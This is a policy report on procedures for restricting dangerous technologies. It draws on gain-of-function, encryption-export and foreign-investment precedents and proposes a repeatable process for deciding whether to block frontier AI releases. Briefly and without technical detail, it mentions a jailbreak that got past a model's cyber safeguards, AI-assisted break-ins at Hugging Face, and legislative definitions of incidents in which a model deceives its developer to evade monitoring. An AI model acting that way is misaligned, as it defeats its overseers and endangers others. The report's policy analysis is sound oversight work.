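Deciding whether to disclose a software flaw is simpler than deciding whether to release a model. Telling a software maker about a flaw mostly helps defenders, whereas releasing a model gives the same tool to everyone. The government also already holds the information about the flaw, so it does not have to take a product away from a company or its customers. For the same reason, the charter gives companies no seat and no right to appeal, which would be much harder to defend in a decision about a developer's own model.

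### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two research teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit influenza much as people do. The teams hoped to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic, but critics feared that an accident with the altered virus would start one. Such work is called gain-of-function research because it gives a pathogen a new or stronger ability.

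On 17 October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The pause at first affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten.

Officials wanted to use the pause to assess the risk, but two expert estimates differed by a factor of at least three million. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, calculated that his own laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on past accidents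 at other high-security laboratories, while Fouchier multiplied the effects of his laboratory's many precautions. His method gives a tiny risk if the precautions fail independently, but a much larger one if a single mistake can defeat several of them.

The government then commissioned a risk assessment, which ran to more than 1,000 pages. It mostly compared the risks of different experiments, because the records of laboratory accidents were too poor for good estimates of absolute risk. Officials can use such a ranking to identify the experiments that need the most care, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

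The pause had no end date and lasted three years and two months. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced it with case-by-case review. After scientific reviewers judged a proposal worth funding, the funding agency checked whether the work could reasonably be expected to create or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. If so, the agency referred the proposal to an HHS group of experts in science, security, law and ethics. The group applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could respond to an accident. The funding agency made the final decision and could attach conditions.

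By January 2023 the group had reviewed three projects. Perhaps very few experiments qualified, but the funding agencies also decided which projects the group saw. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that HHS had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so agencies could interpret the test differently.

The best-known disputed case never reached the group. The NIH funded work on bat coronaviruses through EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit whose partners included the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The NIH decided that the viruses did not meet the definition because nobody had shown that they infected people. In one experiment, mice given an altered virus became sicker than mice given the original. The NIH had told EcoHealth to report unexpected growth in the viruses, and later said EcoHealth had not done so promptly. EcoHealth disputed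 this. The NIH also said these viruses were too distantly related to the one behind Covid-19 to have caused the pandemic.

### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy that made researchers and their institutions responsible for the first check. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered a new pause on "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that there were signs the NIH was still funding risky virus research.

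The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), published by ASPR, the federal agency for health emergencies, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research that might fall into that category can be funded only after an independent third party has reviewed it and concluded that it doesn't. The policy also bans funding for work in countries of concern and restricts it in countries with weak oversight.

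Researchers must now attest in writing whether their work meets the definition. Clemson University (2026) tells its staff that a false statement can bar an offender from federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The definition explicitly includes creating "mirror organisms", hypothetical life forms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones. Existing immune systems might not recognise them.

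Earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new U.S. policy focuses on what the research could lead to, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). A list is easy to apply but misses any pathogen that nobody thought to include. A definition based on consequences can cover new dangers, but reviewers have to predict those consequences and may disagree. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the wording is too vague. Other experts told Infection Control Today that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, 2026).

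The delay also held up research. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told institutions in late July that flagged projects would remain paused until the agency wrote its own instructions. By then, institutions had been waiting for nearly 15 months. Agencies had another 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to publish guidance.

Under the White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research, an interagency group will monitor the use of AI in biology, including research done entirely on computers, but the policy doesn't ban that use, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

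These rules work mainly because the government pays for the research. A privately funded laboratory can often ignore them, as could an AI developer that takes no federal money. Reviewers also see a proposal before the experiment starts, whereas a developer may discover a dangerous skill only after training a model. The disagreement over probabilities is more similar to the AI case, because a developer that multiplies the success rates of several safeguards makes the same assumption Fouchier did.

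### Encryption exports in the 1990s

At the start of the 1990s, the US government treated most strong encryption as a weapon. A company that wanted to sell it abroad needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the NSA. The rules depended largely on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. From 1992, companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. The browser maker Netscape therefore offered a 128-bit version in the United States and a 40-bit version for most of the world.

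Companies knew in advance what they could sell because the limit on key length was a published number, but the limit became obsolete as computers improved. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, breaking a 40-bit key costs about a hundredth as much after ten years. In 1995 a French student used borrowed computers to break a message from Netscape's export version in eight days. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The same machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

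The rules also treated the same code differently depending on whether it was printed or on disk. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export *Applied Cryptography*, a book containing encryption source code, but not a disk with the same code. Supporters of the encryption program PGP exploited this distinction by printing its source code in books, exporting the books legally, and scanning the pages in Europe to rebuild the program. Prosecutors investigated PGP's author, Phil Zimmermann, for about three years before dropping the case in 1996.

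Karn sued, and so did Daniel Bernstein, whose case over the program Snuffle left no binding precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on his course website, also sued. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code. Because the government had just changed the rules, the court sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the controls.

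By then, foreign competitors had weakened the case for the rules. In 1999, researchers led by George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. A criminal could buy one of these or download PGP, so blocking an American sale prevented little. In the terms used earlier for AI models, r was close to zero for any buyer who knew about these alternatives.

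The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. At the end of 1996, it moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department and allowed exports of 56-bit products if their makers promised to develop a way for officials to recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000, it allowed companies to sell encryption of any strength to most private foreign customers after a single technical review. Anyone could publish open-source encryption code online after telling the government where it was posted.

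For years, the controls did leave many ordinary foreign users with weak encryption, because it came with their American software, and intelligence agencies presumably benefited. But some software still supported the weak encryption after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using this export-grade encryption. The flaw, called FREAK, also put American users at risk, although the controls had never been meant to weaken their software.

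A skilled programmer could write strong encryption from a published description, but reproducing a frontier model takes enormous computing power. Restrictions on models may therefore work for longer before foreign alternatives make them ineffective. This difference becomes much smaller once a developer publishes the weights. Encryption is also mainly a defensive tool, so its spread did less harm than the government had feared. The spread of models that write working attacks may do more harm.

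### Deadlines in foreign-investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for threats to national security. The Treasury chairs it, and eight other departments and offices vote, including Defense, Commerce and the White House science office. The Director of National Intelligence assesses the threat from the buyer but does not vote.

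Congress set the current timetable in 2018:

| Stage | Maximum length |
|---|---|
| Initial review | 45 days |
| Investigation, if concerns remain | 45 days |
| Extension in extraordinary circumstances | 15 days |
| President's decision | 15 days |

A case that uses every stage takes 120 days. For simpler deals, companies can file a short declaration, and the committee must respond within 30 days. The committee can also negotiate conditions, such as keeping foreign staff away from sensitive data. Once it clears a deal, it normally cannot review that deal again unless the companies gave false information or seriously violated the agreed conditions.

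In 2023 the committee handled 233 full notices and 109 declarations, far more than the government is likely to handle for frontier models. It investigated 128 of the notices. Companies withdrew 57 notices and refiled about three-quarters of them, which restarts the review period. Sometimes companies need the extra time to negotiate conditions, but a company that fears rejection has little choice if officials suggest that it withdraw and refile. The actual wait can therefore be much longer than the legal maximum.

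The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) keeps most of its work confidential, but a company has some protection against an unexplained order. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, to give up wind farms near a Navy training site in Oregon. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the government should have told Ralls what it planned to do, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The court did not review the president's judgement about national security, because the law doesn't allow courts to do so. Officials can therefore give a company a fair chance to respond without showing it classified evidence.

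Decisions that follow a formal process with a timetable can still be political. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel in January 2025 after the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States failed to agree. President Trump ordered a new review in April and approved the purchase in June, with conditions that included a "golden share" for the government.

A review of this length might be too slow for a frontier model. The weights of GLM-5.3 were due about 140 days after Mythos Preview appeared, so a full 120-day review would have used up most of the time in which a restriction could help. A deal is also easier to define than a model, because it has a buyer, a seller and a closing date, while a developer keeps changing its model and safeguards after release.

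### Procedures that helped and procedures that failed

These four American cases suggest that it matters a great deal who chooses what gets reviewed, though four cases can't prove which procedures work, particularly when officials keep many of the results secret. The NSA had written rules for software flaws after 2010 but left other agencies out. Healey estimates that the number of flaws the government kept fell sharply after the NSC took over, although the scandal over NSA surveillance probably contributed. The pathogen group had sensible criteria, but it depended on referrals from agencies that wanted to fund the research. The independent body in the 2026 policy could correct this if researchers and their institutions send it the right cases.

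Regular reconsideration also helped, leading the government to disclose ten flaws in 2023 that it had previously withheld. The encryption rules did not automatically raise the key-length limit as computers improved, so companies had to fight for each change. The 2014 research pause likewise had no date on which officials had to renew it or let it lapse.

Secrecy did less damage where the people affected could still respond. The *Ralls* ruling gave companies a chance to answer the unclassified case against them. The public has no similar chance in the flaw process, even though its computers remain vulnerable while the board keeps a flaw secret. The published figures are also too incomplete to check whether the board follows its own default of disclosing flaws.

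Deadlines helped most when missing one had a consequence for the government. If the president does not act on a foreign investment within the 15 days allowed, the deal can go ahead. When officials missed the 2025 deadline for a new pathogen policy, the existing pause continued, which hurt researchers rather than the government.

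## Proposals for a standing decision process

Officials deciding whether to restrict a model have to weigh the danger of leaving it available against the cost of taking it away. In June they had no agreed way to do this. A simple rule brings the considerations together. Restrict the model when

p × H × r > C

- **p** is the chance of serious misuse during the restriction period if the model stays available.
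- **H** is the harm that misuse would cause.
- **r** is the share of the harm that the restriction would prevent, given the other tools attackers have.
- **C** is what the restriction costs, including lost sales, interrupted work, and the flaws that defenders fail to fix without the model.

Lost defence belongs only in C. Officials who also lowered r because of it would count it twice.

Suppose p is 5%, H is $10 billion and C is $300 million. The expected harm is then $500 million. If r is 0.2, the restriction prevents $100 million of harm at a cost of $300 million, so officials should not restrict the model. If r is 0.8, it prevents $400 million and is worth the cost. The restriction breaks even at r = 0.6.

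Testers can estimate r by giving the same tasks to several models. They have no similar way to measure p, because there are so few past cases. With r fixed at 0.8, the answer depends on p:

| Chance of serious misuse (p) | Expected harm prevented | Better choice if C is $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $40 million | Leave the model available |
| 2% | $160 million | Leave the model available |
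| 3.75% | $300 million | Either |
| 5% | $400 million | Restrict |
| 20% | $1.6 billion | Restrict |

A developer who puts p at 1% and an official who puts it at 10% could agree on everything else and still reach opposite conclusions in good faith. Experts can easily disagree by this much. Two estimates of the pandemic risk from altered flu viruses differed by a factor of millions. Without a procedure, the official's guess determines the decision, and outsiders can't tell whether it was honest or a pretext.

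A procedure can also improve the estimate of p. Suppose officials think there is an 80% chance that p is 0.5% and a 20% chance that it is 20%, which gives an average of 4.4%. A 90-day restriction would then prevent $352 million of harm on average and cost $300 million, for a net gain of $52 million. If nine days of testing would show which value is right, officials could restrict the model for those nine days and continue only if p is high. The average net gain would then be about $239 million, assuming that risk and cost build up evenly over the 90 days. Real tests are less conclusive, but even a partly informative one could justify a short wait.

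### Voluntary and compulsory testing

Five weeks before the June order, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposed a system that needed no new law. Developers would voluntarily submit their models to CAISI two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI's published test results showed that a model put critical infrastructure at risk, CAISI would tell the cybersecurity agency CISA. The head of CISA could then declare that a significant incident was imminent and use an existing federal fund to help companies and local governments find and fix their weaknesses. The developer would still decide whether to release the model.

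They expected developers to take part to avoid blame. If a company skipped testing and released a model days before an election, for example, people might blame it for any cyberattack that followed. The main developers had already agreed to some testing. On the day the proposal appeared, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreements with CAISI.

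Ball and Frazier doubted that the president could make testing compulsory. They considered three statutes, including the Defense Production Act, the main law on emergency powers over industry, and thought each was a poor fit. They did not discuss export controls, which the Commerce Department used in June. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, Ball later argued that the voluntary system had become an approval system in which nobody knew what a developer had to do to pass. He now wants the government to regulate developers instead of individual models, with certified auditors checking each company against its own published safety framework. This would avoid a queue of models waiting for approval, but a company could write a framework that is easy to meet.

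Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes compulsory testing for the most advanced models. Companies would test their own models, qualified outsiders would check them, and the government would test for the most serious risks before release. Legislation would also authorise officials in advance to take a series of measures, starting with requests for more information, tests or safeguards and going as far as restricting a developer's computing power or placing a capability under stronger public control. Microsoft sells computing power and AI models, so the rules would affect its own business as well as its competitors'.

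Britain has a respected testing institute, AISI, but no law requires developers to use it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British law. Among them, officials have no statutory right to examine a model and no power to halt its deployment, and safeguards for irreversible releases are too weak. The committee thinks ministers accountable to Parliament should decide which risks are acceptable. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

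### A power to block releases

Two days before the government ordered Anthropic to restrict its models, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or reverse a release. He based his plan on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A government agency or an authorised private organisation would test each advanced model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Officials could block a model only for one of these risks, and the law would have to protect developers from favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

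According to Quartz (2026), the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations if their developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The announcement that accompanied the essay, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds fines that are linked to worldwide revenue and increase with repeated violations.

The spending threshold spares small companies, but it also misses any that have a dangerous model. GLM-5.3 showed how quickly a capability can spread beyond the largest American developers. A rule triggered by test results would catch such a model, but only if someone tested it first.

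OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules on 2 June. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, compares the two companies' plans and notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. OpenAI has since asked for stronger public institutions to test models before deployment, and in October it promised further proposals on slowing development.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested going further and having developers prove their models safe before release, as drug companies do. Developers would then have to wait whenever the evidence was unclear. But testing can't prove that a safeguard is unbreakable. Drug approval is also slow, typically taking seven to eight years per drug candidate, according to Amodei. A review a tenth as long would take about nine months, longer than the four to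 seven months by which open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks.

### Resident examiners and training pauses

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, proposes sorting models into hazard levels, much as the government already classifies nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels within six months and decide what safeguards each requires.

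Federal examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to models during development, so they could examine an internal research model like the one behind most of the break-in at Hugging Face. They would not oversee content moderation or business decisions. The paper also proposes civil liability for defence contractors that knowingly hide serious risks. It explains how to match safeguards to danger, but not what happens when a company disputes its model's danger level.

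Anthropic has already brought in outsiders without being ordered to. Johnson reports that staff from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture have "employee-like access" to its models. But they have no public authority, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

In November, Amodei also proposed that developers would have to stop training new models, as well as deploying them, until they had safeguards to match. He prefers this to limits on computing power because a company that builds safeguards faster can resume sooner. Congress would let CAISI, under its new name, decide when a pause is needed. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this as one of five legislative principles, alongside risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

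Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that an American pause would not be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably need an agreement. A pause of a few weeks could still help with a specific problem, such as a classifier that doesn't work well enough yet.

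The main proposals differ most in who has the final say:

| Proposal | Who decides on release | Evidence | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The developer | Published CAISI tests | Two or three weeks before release | Not needed, since the developer can proceed |
| Compulsory testing | The government, within limits set by law | Company, outside and government tests | Before release | Depends on the law |
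| Power to block | The government | Independent assessment of four risks | Before release, or afterwards to reverse it | Promised protection against arbitrary decisions |
| Drug-style approval | A government agency | Developer's proof of safety | Months or years, if it resembles drug approval | The agency, then the courts, as with drugs |
| Hazard levels | The developer, if it meets the required safeguards | Examiners' continuous access | During development | Not described |
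| Training pauses | CAISI | Signs that safeguards have fallen behind | Before training or release | Depends on the law |

### Bills before Congress

Several federal bills would create parts of these systems, but none had become law by early December 2026. The broadest in the House is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that also covered the workforce and cybersecurity. Its requirements for risk management, auditing and incident reports depend on the developer's size, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

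*The Frontier Act* (2026) defines a critical safety incident as theft of, or unauthorised access to, a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Unlike California's law, it counts loss of control even when no one is injured, so it would probably cover break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

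Two other House bills deal with emergencies. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious. Officials would have a better channel than a phone call for learning about problems, but seven days is slow for a bypass that attackers can copy in an afternoon.

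The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm. If capability alone is enough to justify an order, the department could shut down a well-guarded model that nobody had misused.

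Senators have discussed a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that developers would have a duty of care and that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A separate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules, according to Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for legislation, including a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

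Advocacy groups want Congress to go further. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other signatories asked for binding standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to add stricter rules. They would presumably reject Ball's idea of auditing companies against frameworks the companies wrote themselves.

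Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. It may have better prospects in the next Congress. Johnson notes that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called AI regulation a top priority for his party's new majority.

### The case against a power to block

David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that many industries do well under safety regulation. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that pre-release oversight could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington" (Carvao, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). Delay also does more harm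 in AI than in most industries. If a model leads its competitors for only four months, a 60-day review uses up half of that lead.

Officials may also lack the knowledge to use the power well. Amodei concedes that regulators often don't have the information they need to make complicated trade-offs, which is why he previously favoured transparency rules. He changed his mind because he thinks the risks are now clear enough to test for. That argument is reasonable for cybersecurity, but much less so for dangers nobody has yet thought to test for.

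Large companies might benefit from the rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would face accusations of trying to lock in its own dominance. A company with hundreds of safety staff can afford tests and auditors more easily than a new competitor can. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds only reduce this problem, because a growing company eventually crosses them.

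The most serious objection is that officials could abuse the process for political ends. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that they would withhold approval for a model until its developer made concessions. For example, they might ask the developer to explain why the model disagrees with federal policy. Every later administration would inherit this power, including those its creators would trust least.

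The government has already stopped a release without a statutory power to do so. As a result, Rinehart argues in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), a model counts as secure "when the government says so". Refusing to create a statutory power would leave that arrangement in place. Some opponents of regulation accept part of the case for acting. Sacks, for example, called the cyber risks of Mythos "more on the real side", as Leicht and Phillips-Robins note.

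A new law could still make matters worse if it gave officials another power and left their old ones in place. To keep officials from bypassing the new procedure with another letter, Congress would have to make that procedure the only way to stop a release over these risks, and amend the export-control law to match.

### A procedure that officials could repeat

In June, the market-research firm IDC called for a public-private institution that would agree, before the next emergency, on how to decide (*Anthropic, Trump, and Fable 5*, 2026). Whatever institution runs it, a repeatable procedure needs seven parts. The time limits below are illustrative.

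1. **Published triggers.** A case opens when a model passes a published score on a named test, a jailbreak reaches an agreed level of severity, or a developer reports a serious incident. A tip can start an inquiry but not a restriction.
2. **A minimum standard of evidence.** Government testers reproduce the finding and try the same task on the best tools that attackers can already get. Officials write down a range for p, H, r and C, and show how far p would have to change to reverse their decision.
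3. **Graduated measures.** Officials choose the mildest measure that would work, from a stricter classifier or usage limits to vetted access, suspension and withdrawal. Each stronger measure has to justify its extra cost.
4. **Notice and reply.** The developer sees the unclassified evidence and has 72 hours to answer. In an emergency officials can suspend a model first, but they must hear the developer within five days.
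5. **An expiry date.** An emergency suspension ends after 10 days and any other restriction after 60, unless officials renew it with a fresh estimate of r.
6. **Appeal.** A panel outside the agency, with technical experts cleared to see secret evidence, decides within 14 days. The developer can then go to court.
7. **A public record.** Within 30 days officials publish the trigger, the measure and their reasons, without the dangerous technique. They also publish yearly totals that include the cases in which they took no action.

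The expiry date protects the developer and also gives officials a reason to check whether a restriction still serves a purpose, since rival models can make it pointless within months. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) recommends expiry dates and oversight boards to prevent the state from abusing its powers.

The public record would also make settlements easier to check. Rinehart quotes Lutnick's terms for lifting the June order, under which Anthropic agreed to detect security risks proactively and report malicious activity. The quoted terms include no deadlines or measures of success, so nobody outside the talks can judge whether the company has complied.

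### The June finding

Under this procedure, Amazon's report would have opened a case because it described a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Government testers would have checked whether other models could do the same work, as Anthropic's tests indicated. They would also have tried to extend the technique to make Fable 5 build complete attacks, the ability officials said they feared.

If the technique could not be extended, r would be zero and the restriction would have prevented nothing, however large p and H were. Officials would then have closed the case and published a short note. Those who still thought the model dangerous would have needed other evidence.

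If it could be extended, the result would be closer. On the rough ExploitBench comparison, r would be about 0.58 for attackers whose next best tool was GLM-5.2. With H still at $10 billion and C at $300 million, withdrawing Fable 5 would be worthwhile if p were above about 5.2%.

Officials would also have to consider milder measures. Suppose Anthropic could send every cybersecurity request to the older model at a cost of $30 million, and that this would give 90% of the protection of withdrawing the newer model. This would be worthwhile if p were above about 0.6%. Withdrawing the newer model would cost another $270 million and add only the remaining 10% of the protection, so it would be worthwhile only if p were above about 47%.

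That comparison depends heavily on the 90% figure. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get cybersecurity requests past the system that identifies them, so redirecting those requests might stop far fewer attacks. If redirecting gave only half the protection, withdrawal would be worth the extra cost once p passed about 9%. Government testers could have measured the actual protection within days by checking how often the technique got past the stricter setting.

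The finding concerned only Fable 5. If officials also suspected that a partner using Mythos had links to China, they would have had to open a separate case. The mildest measure in that case would have been to close the partner's account, which Anthropic had reportedly already done.

The procedure would have been slower at the start, because reproducing the finding might have taken three days. If the danger was real, attackers could have used that time. Officials could have suspended Fable 5 at once as an emergency, but they would then have had to give Anthropic a hearing by 17 June and fresh evidence by 22 June. The actual order lasted until 30 June. The *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that talks during the shutdown turned to a common technical framework for judging jailbreaks, so the two sides were working out a standard of evidence after the government had already acted.

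### An open-weight model with strong biological skills

Suppose that an American developer plans to publish the weights of a new model in 30 days. Testers remove its refusals and ask novices to complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a pathogen. Of the 50 people who use the new model, 15 (30%) succeed, compared with 5 of the 50 (10%) who use the best model already available for download, so r is about 0.67.

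Suppose a pandemic would cause $1 trillion of harm (H), which is modest for a pandemic, and holding the weights back would cost $300 million (C). If holding them back removes about two-thirds of the risk (r), the developer should do so when the chance that release leads to a pandemic (p) is above about 0.045%, or roughly 1 in 2,200. Nobody can estimate such a small chance with any confidence. The restriction prevents $67 million of expected harm if p is 1 in 10,000 and $6.7 billion if p is 1 in 100. A trial of this size leaves r imprecise too, but the uncertainty about p matters far more.

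When officials have so little evidence, the most important consideration is which mistake they can correct. Wrongly holding the weights for 60 days delays the developer and its users by 60 days, but no later decision can recall weights that officials wrongly allowed to be published. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer for irreversible releases, while keeping it on the government for models that run on the developer's servers.

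American free-speech law may obstruct a standing decision process. If a court treated a model's weights as protected speech, the burden of proof would fall on the government instead of the developer. Congress could reduce the risk by sending these cases to a judge from the start.

The expiry rule also needs to change for holds on model weights. If a restriction on an online service lapses by mistake, officials can impose it again, but they cannot recall weights once they are released. When an official misses a deadline on a hold, the case should go straight to a judge, and the hold should stay in place until the judge rules.

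In the meantime, the developer could offer the model on its own servers with strict classifiers and give vetted vaccine researchers fuller access. It could also retrain the model without the most dangerous biological material, as Moonshot did with material on cyberattacks, and submit that version for testing. These options would keep most of the model's benefits available to most people, though not to those who need to run it privately.

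Officials would face a harder choice at each renewal. Defences against pathogens would barely improve in sixty days, and repeated renewals could turn into an indefinite ban. The estimate of r limits that risk. If a foreign developer published an equally capable model five months later, r would fall close to zero and officials would have to lift the hold. They should have strengthened other defences by then, because they could no longer rely on the restriction.

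### Where the procedure would still fail

If the biological model had come from a Chinese developer, American officials could have tested it only after publication. They could have warned hosting companies and sped up defences, but they could not have used the procedure to restrict its release.

The process is also weak for models that developers keep internal. Reported incidents could trigger a case, but only after something had gone wrong and the developer had noticed. Catching problems earlier would require resident examiners or conditions on training, both of which are more intrusive than a review before release.

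Officials would also be tempted to use the emergency track for every decision, because suspending a model first and explaining later is easier than preparing a case. A 10-day limit reduces the damage, but 10 days can be a long time for a company whose customers have built their products on the model. Publishing how often the panel overturned emergency suspensions would show whether officials were overusing them.

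Classified evidence would also remain a problem. A panel with security clearances can examine an intelligence report that the developer can't see, but its members may not know enough about the model to notice errors in it. A panel can make officials state and defend their estimate of p, but it can't calculate p itself, so two careful panels could still reach different decisions on the same evidence.

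The easiest way for officials to bypass the procedure would still be to phone a developer and ask it to delay a release, which would leave no public record. Congress could require officials to log such requests and disclose them after a few months, but it would have to rely on them to report their own calls.
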